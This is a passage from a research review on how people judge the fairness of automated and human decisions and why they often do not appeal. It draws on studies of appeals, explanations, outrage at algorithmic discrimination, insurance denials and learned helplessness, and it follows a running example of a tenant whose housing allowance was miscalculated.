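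In 2020, an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues had produced a more discouraging result. Yurrita and colleagues report that none of its appeal designs improved decision subjects' perceptions of fairness. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because an appeal can make a process seem easier to correct without making people feel heard. But they make it risky to assume that an appeal button will make a system seem fair.

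*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) compared an appeal with other safeguards in nine online surveys in the United States, with 384 to 538 respondents each. Respondents read 20 to 30 short descriptions of companies' algorithmic decisions, such as whom to hire or which insurance claims to pay, and rated how legitimate each one was from −100 to 100.

Four of the surveys included safeguards and used a notice that a computer had made the decision as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, the chance to appeal to a review board raised the rating by 4.5 points in one survey and 8.3 in another. It made no significant difference in the other two, where some decisions depended partly on the person's race or the day of the week. Notices themselves seem to have done little to raise ratings. Decisions described without any safeguard averaged 25.5 in one survey, while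 decisions with a notice or another safeguard averaged 18.6 in a comparable one.

Being able to appeal helped most when the outcome was bad, as the fair-process effect would predict. Ratings of bad outcomes averaged −4 when the description mentioned no safeguard and 18 when the person could appeal, while ratings of good outcomes averaged 33 and 36. The 22-point difference for bad outcomes probably overstates the effect of an appeal, because the two averages come from different surveys. Even when an appeal was available, people rated bad outcomes well below good ones.

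Reasons can have a larger effect than notices, provided they concern the individual case. Henning and Langenbach (2024) recruited 4,250 people in Germany for *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, matching the sample to the population by age, gender and education. Participants rated decisions by public authorities about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. In the daycare case, the authority refused a mother's request. Depending on the version, it gave her no reason, cited "applicable regulations", described the general rule, told her the centres she had chosen were full, or told her she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

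Across the three cases, giving a specific cause for an automated decision raised its fairness rating by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason. Explaining what would have changed the result raised it by 1.1 points, and stating a general rule raised it by 0.5. When an official had signed the letter, the specific cause and the explanation of what would have changed the result raised the rating by less (0.8 and 0.7 points, respectively).

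A newer experiment casts doubt on more general explanations. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) had 929 people in Germany take on fictional profiles and state their preferences for things like work tasks or a kindergarten place. An AI system then supposedly made the allocations. Each participant got their preferred option in two of four scenarios. Some received no explanation, some a short summary of the factors involved, and others a technical description with a diagram of a neural network.

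In a study by Esch and colleagues, getting the outcome they wanted raised participants' rating of its fairness by 1.44 points on a five-point scale. It also raised their rating of the procedure by 0.83 points, although the outcome was unrelated to the procedure's quality. The study found strong evidence that the amount of explanation had no effect, even among people who got a bad outcome, where the fair-process effect should be strongest.

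The two German experiments are more compatible than they first appear. Esch and colleagues explained how the system worked in general but acknowledge that they did not explain why a participant got a particular result. The specific reasons that Henning and Langenbach found most effective did explain the participant's result. Esch and colleagues also didn't test voice or the chance to correct a mistake, so their experiment provides little evidence about appeals. It does show that a rating of procedural fairness may partly reflect whether the person won. This could account for some of the apparent effect of procedure on acceptance in studies that don't hold the outcome constant.

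### The pacification objection

If fair treatment helps people accept unfavourable decisions, an authority can also use it to get them to accept wrong ones. MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" for this reason. An authority can easily let people state their case and treat them with dignity and respect, and doing so may distract them from outcomes they would otherwise dispute.

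MacCoun gives two examples from when he was researching injury lawsuits. In one, a colleague watched lawyers work out a settlement in front of a judge. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that the plaintiff would reject it because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on his robe and had her tell her story from the witness chair, in a courtroom with no audience. She then agreed to the settlement. In the other, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, in the hope that fewer clients would contest their claims.

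In 1952, the sociologist Erving Goffman described a similar process that con artists call "cooling the mark out", which means helping a victim accept the loss and go home quietly. He thought shops' complaint departments did much the same for dissatisfied customers.

In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, a reference to "applicable regulations" raised the fairness rating by 0.30 points for automated decisions and 0.39 for decisions by an official. The reference gave the reader no information about the case, since a public authority is supposed to follow the regulations anyway. For automated decisions, the increase was about a quarter of the effect of stating a specific cause. Participants may reasonably have taken the sentence as an assurance that the authority had not acted arbitrarily, but an office could add it to every letter, including those with mistakes.

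People who get a say that changes nothing can also end up more resentful than people who never had one. The psychologist Robert Folger called this the "frustration effect". By the mid-1990s, conflicting data had led Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues to review the role of voice again in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* (1996). If people react badly to a sham hearing, the hearing could provoke objections instead of preventing them.

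But that only happens if they notice that the hearing is a sham. In a case MacCoun mentions, Los Angeles city councillors visibly ignored a lawyer's presentation and then ruled against his client. An appeal court held that citizens have a right to "courteous treatment". Someone who types an explanation into a web form cannot tell whether anyone reads it.

Tyler has responded to the objection by arguing that the research describes what makes people satisfied with legal authorities and is neutral about whether they *should* be. He and others in the field have also stressed that fair procedures help people cooperate when their interests differ and resources are scarce. He has acknowledged the danger too. In 1986, he and Kathleen McGraw argued that socialisation teaches people to focus on opportunities to speak when they have little actual control over decisions.

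Researchers also disagree about whether to trust the judgements people make before or after they know the outcome. Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind found in 1999 that people choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one most likely to get them a good result, while those who already had their result judged the procedure by how well they had been treated. The second group may have been making the best of something it could no longer change. Tyler and his colleagues instead thought that the people choosing in advance had overestimated their own self-interest, and that the later judgements rested on real experience. MacCoun finds some merit in both interpretations.

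Tyler's replies are a reasonable defence of fair treatment as something people value in its own right. But an office that depends on complaints to find its mistakes can still miss them when people feel fairly treated. Ines could be right to appreciate a courteous letter, but if she doesn't complain, she is still 140 euros short and the office doesn't find out about the fault in the register.

### Does perceived fairness track correctness?

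One argument discussed in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* is that people use the fairness of a court's procedures to estimate how likely it is that the court found the truth and punished justly. If so, a person who accepts an unfavourable decision is guessing that it is accurate, and the reliability of that guess depends on how often procedures that seem fair lead to correct decisions. If they usually did, people's sense of fairness would still be useful to an overseer.

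Thibaut and Walker's own work suggests that the clues can mislead. The students preferred the adversarial procedure, but elsewhere in their research, that procedure gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of the available facts than the inquisitorial one did. Thibaut and Walker later recommended inquisitorial procedures for disputes about what is true and adversarial ones for conflicts of interest. MacCoun doubts that real disputes divide so neatly. But whether a lodger has moved to Portugal is clearly a question about what is true, and the procedure that seems fairest may not be the most accurate way to settle it.

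Most of the experiments with algorithms can't answer the question, because they didn't vary whether the decision was right. Participants couldn't tell whether Kim would have repaid the loan or whether the daycare centres were full. Martin and Waldman came closer when they told respondents that a decision had depended partly on race. An appeal then raised the average legitimacy rating only from −34 to −32, which was not a significant change. People evidently withhold approval when they can see a serious fault. But these respondents knew about the use of race only because the researchers told them, and a company is unlikely to disclose that in a refusal letter.

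Some features that make a decision seem fairer may also help people find mistakes. Suppose the city rewrites its letter to Ines. One version assures her that it calculated her allowance under the applicable regulations, and another lists the three incomes it counted, including the lodger's. Judging by Henning and Langenbach's results, she would probably find either version fairer than a bare total, and the second fairer still. Only the second would let her see that the office had counted the lodger, who moved out in March. The most important question for oversight is whether specific reasons help people tell wrong decisions from right ones, and no experiment described here tested that.

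*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats public acceptance and performance as separate goals. A system can work well and still lack legitimacy if the people subject to it don't believe it has the right to decide. By the same logic, people can accept a system that makes many mistakes. Abiri recommends an impartial review of decisions, with remedies that correct the underlying rules as well as the individual result.

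People's sense that a decision is fair seems to be a poor guide to whether it is correct, unless they can check the facts themselves. When they can't, they have to rely on things like courtesy, a plausible reason or the option to appeal, and an office can provide all of these even when its decision is wrong.

### From fairness ratings to appeals

None of the experiments on algorithmic decisions recorded whether anyone filed an appeal. Participants answered questions by moving a slider or ticking a box, usually about a decision that affected someone else. Evidence about how people behave comes from older, mostly correlational research on decisions made by humans.

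The closest parallel to an appeal comes from a study of court-ordered arbitration that Lind and colleagues published in 1993. People with civil lawsuits in American federal courts had to go through arbitration first, but they could reject the award and ask for a trial. MacCoun reports that their decision to accept the award was more strongly associated with how fair they found the procedure (0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20), measured on a common scale.

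Lind and colleagues later surveyed 996 people who had been fired or laid off. How the employer treated them during the dismissal was the strongest correlate of whether they sued, stronger than the amount they could expect to win. Interviews four months later suggested that bad treatment was more likely a cause of the lawsuits than something people complained about after deciding to sue. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making workers feel they were treated honestly and respectfully. However, some of the workers who didn't sue may have had a strong case.

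Research on primary care doctors is consistent with this. In recordings of office visits, those who had never been sued for malpractice spent more time with their patients, explained more and did more to encourage them to talk than those who had been sued. There was no such difference among surgeons.

People's behaviour can also differ from their attitudes. In a survey of Californians by Tyler and Huo (2002), trust in the authorities and fair treatment were good predictors of whether people accepted a decision (coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32), but much weaker predictors of whether they complied with it (0.12 and 0.06). Tyler and Huo attributed this to fear of punishment, which can make people comply whatever they think of the decision. Appealing is different from complying, but people may also decide whether to appeal for reasons unrelated to fairness.

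A fair procedure can even lead to more contesting. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced compulsory arbitration hearings for car accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to reduce the load on its courts. The hearings were informal and quick, and neither side had to accept the result. So many people chose to have a hearing that private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, and cases took longer to finish. When researchers asked people why they wanted a hearing, the most common answer was to tell their side of the story. If an agency makes its appeals equally approachable, more people may appeal, even if it also explains its first decisions well enough that fewer feel wronged.

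## Do people object less when a machine decides?

Suppose two tenants each lose 140 euros because of the same mistake in the population register. One gets a letter from an official who worked out the new allowance by hand, and the other gets a letter saying that a program did it. It isn't obvious which tenant is more likely to object. Many people don't trust machines to make decisions about human lives, so the second tenant might be quicker to suspect a mistake. But people also get angry about decisions because they see spite, greed or prejudice behind them, and a program has no such motives. Without that anger, the second tenant might let the matter go. The second tenant might also be less likely to object if, as Esko and Koulu worry, people assume computers are correct and objective.

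### Less outrage at an algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies with more than 3,900 participants. In most of them, people read about a technology company that discriminated against women when screening job applications, and were told that either a human resources specialist or an algorithm had done the screening. The story was based on an Amazon recruiting algorithm, later scrapped, that marked down CVs with phrases like "women's chess club captain".

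In the main comparison, with 770 Americans, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist (59 against 75), which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. In another of the studies, 225 men rated whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination. Their ratings averaged 67 when the specialist had done the screening and 49 when the algorithm had. The researchers had told them that the law required proof of prejudice, so they may just have been applying that rule.

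Knowing about an algorithm's makers can change how people react to it. Participants who read that the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly were about as outraged at the algorithm as at a human (5.83 and 5.85 on a seven-point scale). Outrage was lower, at 4.96, when the company was said to treat women equally. A rejected applicant would rarely know anything about the programmers.

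The effect on outrage isn't large. In two of the studies, the first few hundred participants showed no significant difference, so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants in this way can turn a chance difference into a finding, but the researchers registered the extra recruitment in advance and the results also passed a stricter statistical test. People were also less outraged at the algorithm in all five further versions of the experiment, which covered discrimination by race, age and gender. The largest of these, with 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, showed the smallest effect (about a quarter of a standard deviation).

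These ratings are of the discrimination itself, but an appeal goes to the organisation responsible. Bigman and colleagues also measured anger at the company. Before participants knew of any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that used an algorithm than at one that used a specialist (24 against 11 out of 100). Once they learned of the discrimination, their anger rose to 65 for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the one with the specialist, which was not a significant difference. Using an algorithm therefore did not reduce anger at the company in that study, although asking the same people twice may have influenced their second answers.

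The participants were also bystanders who had been told about the discrimination. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but the difference among women was just short of statistical significance. People harmed by the discrimination may therefore react differently from those who only read about it.

### Worse offers and unfair splits

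Customers seem to make similar assumptions about a seller's motives. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found that people who got a worse offer than they expected were more satisfied, and more likely to buy, if it came from an AI agent instead of a human. They assumed the AI had no selfish intentions. People also gave the AI less credit for a good offer, because they didn't see any kindness behind it either. Garvey and colleagues concluded that AI agents "may partially bypass consumer resistance to unfavorable treatment".

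Customers see stronger intentions in a company's AI agent when the company makes it seem more human, according to *Bad News?* (2023). Bigman and colleagues tried something similar by describing the screening algorithm as having humanlike tastes and opinions. Participants then thought it was more prejudiced (60 versus 46), but they were no more outraged. Evidently, people's anger doesn't depend only on how prejudiced they think the algorithm is.

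Some evidence also comes from decisions with real money. *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*, by Whitehead, describes a game in which a partner proposed to keep 90 cents of a dollar and give the participant 10. Participants were more willing to accept this split from an AI than from a human, although many turned it down in both cases, according to TechRound. The difference fits a review of more than 110 experiments by Chugunova and Sele (2020), who concluded that people behave more rationally and less emotionally towards automated agents than towards other people.

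Still, turning down an unfair split is different from appealing. In games of this kind, a participant who refuses gives up 10 cents to stop the partner from getting 90. That may be satisfying when the partner is a person, but there is little point in punishing a program. Someone who appeals a benefit cut, by contrast, may get money back. If people calculate more coolly when they deal with a machine, they might drop appeals they would have filed out of anger and keep the ones they expect to win. Medicare Advantage members usually win their appeals, so they would often benefit from calculating this way.

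### More distrust of the process

The strongest evidence that people distrust automated decisions comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. For *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (2023), Treyger, Taylor and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 5,000 Americans. Each respondent read two stories. In the first, an employer turned down a well-qualified job applicant after assessing a CV and a video interview. In the second, a state agency wrongly suspected an unemployed person of fraud and refused to pay benefits. In one version of each story an AI algorithm made the assessment, and in the other people did.

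In the hiring story, 65% of respondents thought the process was unfair when AI made the assessment, compared with 23% when people did. For the benefits story, the figures were 70% and 42%. The second difference is probably somewhat exaggerated because everyone read the hiring story first, and those who had just read about an AI rejection judged the next AI decision more harshly. But even among respondents who hadn't read about an AI rejection, 65% thought the AI's fraud check was unfair.

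People also tend to see human judges as fairer than automated ones. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) report two US experiments that used stories about consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. They varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was understandable. Participants thought the proceedings were fairer with a human judge, a difference Chen and colleagues call the human-AI fairness gap.

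A hearing or an understandable decision narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, and being heard raised the ratings of both. To close the gap, however, the AI may have to offer more than the human does. Chen and colleagues report, for example, that people find an AI proceeding with a hearing just as fair as a human one without a hearing, and they suggest offering AI hearings in cases where a human judge would have decided without one. An agency that replaced its officials with a program but kept the same procedure couldn't count on that result.

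### Suspecting prejudice or suspecting a mistake

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate bias from error. RAND's respondents were much more likely to expect errors from AI than from people. In the hiring story, 80% agreed that an AI process might fail to identify the best candidates, compared with 60% for a human process. But similar shares agreed that the AI and human processes might be biased against certain groups (55% and 53%). Among those who thought the hiring process was unfair, more suspected bias when people had made the decision (73%) than when AI had (63%).

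Among respondents who gave an opinion on humans and AI in general, about two-thirds said humans make more accurate decisions, and nearly six in ten said AI makes less biased ones. Chen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The fairness gap between human and AI judges had more to do with how accurate and thorough people thought the judge was than with whether the person in the case had a voice or felt understood.

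People may therefore be less likely to suspect a machine of prejudice than a person, and more likely to suspect it of a mistake. If so, a woman rejected by a sexist screening algorithm might be less angry than one rejected by a sexist manager, while a tenant whose allowance was miscalculated might be more suspicious if a program had calculated it. The tenant would still have to work out that this particular figure was wrong. RAND's respondents didn't have to, because the story told them the unemployed person was eligible.

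Not everyone sees machines as free of prejudice. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The short conference abstract doesn't explain why this contradicts the earlier work. Attitudes may also differ between groups. In RAND's hiring story, the share of respondents who called the process unfair was higher for AI than for a human, by 45 percentage points among non-Hispanic white people and 37 among everyone else. One possible reason is that people who have experienced prejudice have less confidence in the human alternative.

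People may care less about who made a decision when it is about them. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues report ten studies of how consumers react to decisions such as whether their own application is accepted. People were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a human, but the difference was smaller for rejections. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explained in Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms* that people protect their self-worth by blaming the decision-maker, "no matter who or what made the decision".

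This seems to conflict with Garvey and colleagues' finding that people took bad news better from an AI. The type of bad news may explain the difference. A seller profits from a poor offer, so a customer has reason to suspect greed, whereas a rejected application feels like a judgement on the applicant whether a person or an AI makes the decision. A refused insurance claim can prompt both reactions, because the insurer keeps the money and tells the patient that the treatment wasn't necessary.

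### From anger to action

RAND also asked respondents how likely they would be to take various kinds of action if the story had happened to them. Treyger and colleagues report the answers of those who thought the process was unfair:

| Somewhat or very likely to | Benefits, human | Benefits, AI | Hiring, human | Hiring, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complain or appeal | 80% | 87% | 46% | 49% |
| Join a class action | 56% | 61% | 42% | 48% |
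| Sue | 41% | 43% | 28% | 25% |
| Do nothing | 33% | 24% | 57% | 57% |

Respondents were more willing to act against an AI decision than a human one wherever the difference was statistically significant. This was true of class actions in both stories. In the benefits story, it was also true of complaints and appeals, and fewer people expected to do nothing when the AI decided. The differences were modest, at five to nine percentage points.

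The table understates how much the decision-maker mattered, because far more people thought the process was unfair when AI was involved. In the benefits story, 70% of the AI version's readers called the process unfair, and 87% of these said they would probably complain or appeal. That is about 61% of everyone who read that version, compared with 33% for the human version. The same calculation for the hiring story gives 32% for the AI version and 11% for the human version. These figures leave out people who thought the process was fair but would have appealed anyway, and there may have been more of them among readers of the human versions.

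The answers are also poor forecasts of behaviour. Some respondents said both that they would probably do nothing and that they would probably take some action. In both versions of the benefits story, more than three-quarters of those who thought the process was unfair expected to complain or appeal. In 2024, people appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials. Some of those patients presumably agreed with the denial, but ticking a box in a survey is also much easier than filing an appeal.

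Anger and the wish for a remedy don't always go together. Bigman and colleagues asked 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies to imagine that their company's hiring had been biased against women. They were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible, especially if they said they knew a lot about AI. But there was no significant difference in how much they wanted the company to apologise, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small difference.

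In *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) tested whether collective action depends on who discriminates, AI or humans. In the study, 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States read an invented news report about AI discriminating against women, human experts or officials doing so, or an unrelated topic. In both countries, participants thought the discrimination was less threatening to women when it came from AI. In Türkiye, threat ratings averaged 4.5 out of 7 for AI, 5.6 for humans and 3.3 among those who read the unrelated report.

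Despite this, the three groups were about equally willing to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment. But reading about human discrimination didn't make participants more willing to act than reading about an unrelated topic did, so the experiments could hardly have shown whether discrimination by AI has a weaker effect. Many participants may have been close to the top of the scale, since women in the Turkish study averaged 6 out of 7 across all conditions. Akay and colleagues note that killings of women had been in the Turkish news shortly before the first study, and restrictions on abortion in the American news before the second.

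Nobody seems to have tested whether people actually appeal less when a machine decides. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared real appeals against human and machine decisions that were otherwise identical. Most of the experiments on attitudes were published in 2022 or 2023, and attitudes may have changed as people have gained experience with AI. RAND's results suggest that bad experiences could increase distrust. In its study, 80% of respondents who read two stories about AI decisions wanted more oversight of such decisions, compared with 57% of those who read none.

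Even people who distrust a machine's decision might not appeal if they doubt that anyone will listen. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) predicted that job seekers would value a right to appeal more when a human was already involved than when AI decided alone, because speaking up has more effect when a human authority can act on it. The paper acknowledged that the opposite was possible, since an appeal could make up for the missing human. If the prediction is right, some applicants may think an AI decision is unfair and still see no point in objecting.

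## Why do people who think a decision is wrong let it stand?

Marek, one of Ines's neighbours, is sure the office made a mistake about his lodger, but he doesn't appeal. He may have a good reason. Under a simple rule, a person appeals if p × V is greater than C, where p is the person's estimate of the chance of winning, V is the value of winning, and C is the burden of appealing in time, money and stress.

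Suppose Marek also loses 140 euros a month from April until the register drops the old address at the end of the year. Winning an appeal would then be worth 1,260 euros. To appeal, he would have to make phone calls, fill in forms and find proof that the lodger has left, and he would pay 300 euros to avoid that work. He thinks one appeal in five succeeds, so he values an appeal at 0.2 × 1,260 = 252 euros. That is less than 300, so he doesn't appeal. If his true chance is 52%, an appeal is worth 655 euros, and he has given up an expected gain of 655 − 300 = 355 euros.

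Marek would appeal if he put his chances above 24%, or if he valued the effort at less than 252 euros. He could also underestimate the amount at stake. If the letter mentions only April, he may think the dispute is about 140 euros, and then even a certain win wouldn't be worth the effort.

Marek's calculation leaves out the other tenants, whom his appeal might also help. He would bear the whole burden of appealing and get only his own 1,260 euros, so dropping the appeal can be sensible for him even though the city would benefit from receiving it.

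People don't literally do this sum, and some appeal because they are angry or want someone to hear their story. But the rule helps sort the evidence. Nearly all of it comes from American health insurance and doesn't separate denials made by a program from those made by a person.

### Underestimating the odds

Marek's percentages come from a survey of 1,340 American adults by Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher. Her *Battling Prior Authorization Over the Holidays* reports that most respondents thought people win insurance appeals 20% of the time or less, while 52% of those who had appealed had won. *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024), her article on the survey, reports that patients who underestimated the success rate were less likely to appeal their own denials. This is a correlation, and some people may have decided not to appeal and only later told themselves that appeals never work.

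Pessimism about appeals is sometimes justified. An estimate that 20% of appeals succeed is far too low for Medicare Advantage, where insurers reversed 80.7% of appealed denials in 2024, but it is close to the 25% that Aetna reversed in Texas. To judge their chances, patients would need the figures for their own insurer, and until recently few insurers published any.

The 52% may also overstate the chances of people who don't appeal. If people with weak cases tend not to appeal, the appeals that are filed will be stronger than average. But some people who would struggle to appeal alone have good cases. *Addressing Financial Barriers to Health Care Among People Who are Low-Income* describes advocates in New York City who resolved 81% of their clients' service denials. In one case, an insurer had refused a special knee prosthesis because the provider had entered the wrong billing code. Only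 22 of the 244 problems in the study were service denials, and people who find an advocate may differ from those who don't.

In its 2025 survey of privately insured adults, the Commonwealth Fund asked people who hadn't appealed a denial why they hadn't. AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026) reports the answers for refusals of prior authorisation, and Fierce Healthcare's *Commonwealth Fund* reports them for refusals to pay after treatment. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) reports the results of an earlier survey, from 2023, which combined both kinds of denial and included people with public insurance. Respondents could choose more than one reason.

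| Reason for not appealing | 2025, prior authorisation | 2025, payment | 2023, any denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it would make no difference | 43% | 55% | No such option in the results |
| Unsure of the right to appeal | 34% | 56% | 45% |
| Unsure whom to contact | 32% | 34% | 40% |
| No time | Not reported | Not reported | 23% |
| Some other reason | Not reported | Not reported | 5% |

Fierce Healthcare reports that 55% believed an appeal *would* make a difference. This must be a mistake, because the figure appears among the reasons for not appealing, and the Commonwealth Fund itself writes that many people expected an appeal to make no difference.

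The 2023 survey had no category for futility, and only 5% of respondents chose "some other reason". Two years later, when people could say that an appeal would be pointless, about half of them did. Respondents evidently pick from the reasons they are given, so a survey can miss a common reason by leaving it off the list.

### Not knowing about the right

Some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. External review is especially little known. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they had no such right. Awareness was highest among people on Medicare (58%), followed by those on Medicaid (45%) and marketplace plans (34%). Low awareness probably helps explain why people with HealthCare.gov plans took only about 4% of their lost internal appeals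 to an outside reviewer.

Some people also don't challenge a medical bill they think is wrong because they aren't sure they have the right to. In the 2023 Commonwealth Fund survey, 45% of insured working-age adults said they or a family member had received a bill in the past year for something they thought was free or covered. Only 45% of them contacted the provider or insurer to challenge it, which implies that about a quarter of insured working-age adults let such a bill stand. The most common reason for not challenging a bill was being unsure of the right to do so (54%), followed by the sum being too small (29%), a lack of time (25%) and not knowing whom to contact (25%).

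Some of those bills were probably correct, since people often misunderstand what their insurance covers. But 38% of those who did object said at least one bill was reduced or cancelled.

### What it costs to object

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, call the effort of dealing with a bureaucracy "administrative burden" and divide it into three kinds of cost. According to Yaver's *How Prior Authorization Drives Inequality in Health Care*, learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists and whether one qualifies, compliance costs from filling in forms and following instructions, and psychological costs from stress, anxiety and a loss of autonomy. Moynihan's *Administrative Burdens Are Bad for Your Health* compares being an insured American to having an administrative job that requires specialised knowledge but offers no training.

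Members of the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups described all of these burdens. Nathan, whose wife had cancer, tried to find out why their insurer wouldn't pay for genetic testing and got eight different answers from eight people. Sally, who was contesting the bill for an ultrasound, was transferred between departments and left voicemails that nobody returned for two or three days. Oscar was busy and worried that an unpaid bill would hurt his credit rating, so he paid for his lab tests without objecting.

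Waiting for an answer can also be a financial risk, even when the appeal costs nothing to file. More than 60% of people who had challenged a refusal to pay and received a decision said it took a month or longer. Some people in the focus groups said that while they waited, their doctor or hospital threatened to send the bill to debt collectors.

Appeals take time and effort even when people know they have a good chance of winning. Yaver had taken a generic drug for years when her doctor doubled the dose. The insurer required a new authorisation and then refused it. Her doctor tried to appeal but struggled to find time between patients for the long waits on hold. Yaver had written a book about insurance denials and knew that about half of appeals succeed, but she still expected to stay on the lower dose.

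Doctors and hospitals also weigh the cost of an appeal against the chance of winning. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which providers' appeals cost roughly half the revenue that insurers had denied. At that cost, an average appeal pays off only if the chance of winning is better than even.

### Learning to give up

People revise their beliefs about their chance of winning after they try to contest a decision. In the late 1960s, the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks. Some dogs could stop the shocks by pressing a panel, while others got the same shocks but couldn't stop them. Later, all the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier, but most of those that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks didn't escape. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness, because the dogs seemed to have learned that nothing they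 did would matter.

In 1978, Martin Seligman, Lyn Abramson and John Teasdale adapted the theory of learned helplessness to account for how people explain their failures. A tenant who loses an appeal may well try again if she blames a careless clerk, but if she concludes that the office never listens, she may give up on every later dispute.

In 2016, after decades of research on the brain, Maier and Seligman reversed the main idea of learned helplessness. They now argued that passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and that animals have to learn that they have control. Under the original theory, people would start out willing to object and stop after failing. The revision suggests that some may stay passive until they have seen an objection work, even if they have never lost an appeal. Both versions draw on experiments with electric shocks, so applying them to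 decisions about housing allowance is a large extrapolation.

A survey of doctors offers some closer evidence that people learn from failure. Shryock reports that when the American Medical Association asked physicians in 2025 why they don't appeal refusals of prior authorisation, 59% said past experience suggested the appeal would fail. Another 52% mentioned a lack of staff time, and 49% said the patient couldn't wait. The doctors may be right about the insurers they deal with. But once a practice stops appealing, it no longer finds out whether its chances have improved.

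People can also avoid a bad organisation instead of arguing with it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving ("exit") from complaining ("voice"). Exit can make complaints less useful, because the customers who care most about quality may leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient while its most demanding customers switched to lorries.

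People who lost Medicaid coverage in Iowa got around the decision in a way that resembles exit. *Purged from the Rolls* reports that none of the people interviewed managed to appeal. Instead, 29 had enrolled again and 12 had found other insurance. One said of the renewed coverage, "I don't know how long that's gonna last." Enrolling again gives people most of what they would have won on appeal, but the agency receives a new application with no indication that the earlier decision was wrong.

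Prisoners can't switch to another messaging provider. For *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time*, Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 formerly incarcerated people and 5 relatives in the Puget Sound region of the United States about prison tablets and messaging kiosks. Prison staff read and blocked messages, often for reasons the participants couldn't work out. One said that censors could let an image through to one person and block the same image for another. The same participant felt "completely defeated" after trying to get a problem fixed, because it was never anybody's fault. Another complained repeatedly after losing contact with family before learning that no appeal was possible.

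Some participants became grateful for whatever still worked. One called this "technology Stockholm syndrome", and another said that after a phone call that worked for its full 20 minutes, "you just have to kinda consider yourself lucky". Anyone asking these users if they were satisfied could easily have mistaken their low expectations for approval. The sample was small, participants recruited others they knew, and staff made many of the decisions, so the study is evidence of how resignation feels, but not of how often automation causes it.

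### Do companies encourage resignation?

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) describe a similar experience among people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They call this digital resignation, consider it a rational response to surveillance, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. For example, according to an article published by CNHI, companies often deliberately make the options for limiting data collection confusing and inconvenient, which discourages people from using them.

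The same could happen with appeals. If a company makes its appeal form hard to find, fewer people appeal this year, and those who gave up may not look for the form next time. John, a patient in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups who needed physical therapy, suspected that insurers refuse the first request to "see whether or not you'll actually fight them on it". Yaver likewise describes the obstacles as an intended part of the system.

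Insurers save money when a patient gives up, so they have a motive to make appeals difficult, but it is harder to show that they act on it. A phone line may be badly run simply because running it well costs more, and American insurers have to tell patients how to appeal. More convincing evidence would be internal documents, or a pattern of companies putting the most obstacles in front of the appeals they were most likely to lose. Draper and Turow's claim doesn't depend on intent, however, because people can learn from ordinary practices that objecting is useless, even if nobody planned it.

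Wanting control over one's data is also different from disputing a decision with a date and an amount of money attached. Even where resignation is common, it may not be complete. Grant (2021) summarises a study of 1,008 German internet users who felt uncertain and powerless about how companies handled their data but didn't think protecting their privacy was entirely futile. *Data disaffection* (Grover, Widera and Ananny, 2025) focuses on the shared feelings that connect data collection with people's disengagement. CNHI's article uses the same term and stresses that disaffection isn't apathy. If so, some people who have stopped objecting still care about the result and might object if they had a realistic chance.

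People may also feel less in control of a system that works well. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. In some descriptions officials did the work, and in others AI did routine tasks more efficiently. Compared with the descriptions of officials, the descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also increased the feeling of having lost control by 0.36 points, from 4.14 on a seven-point scale.

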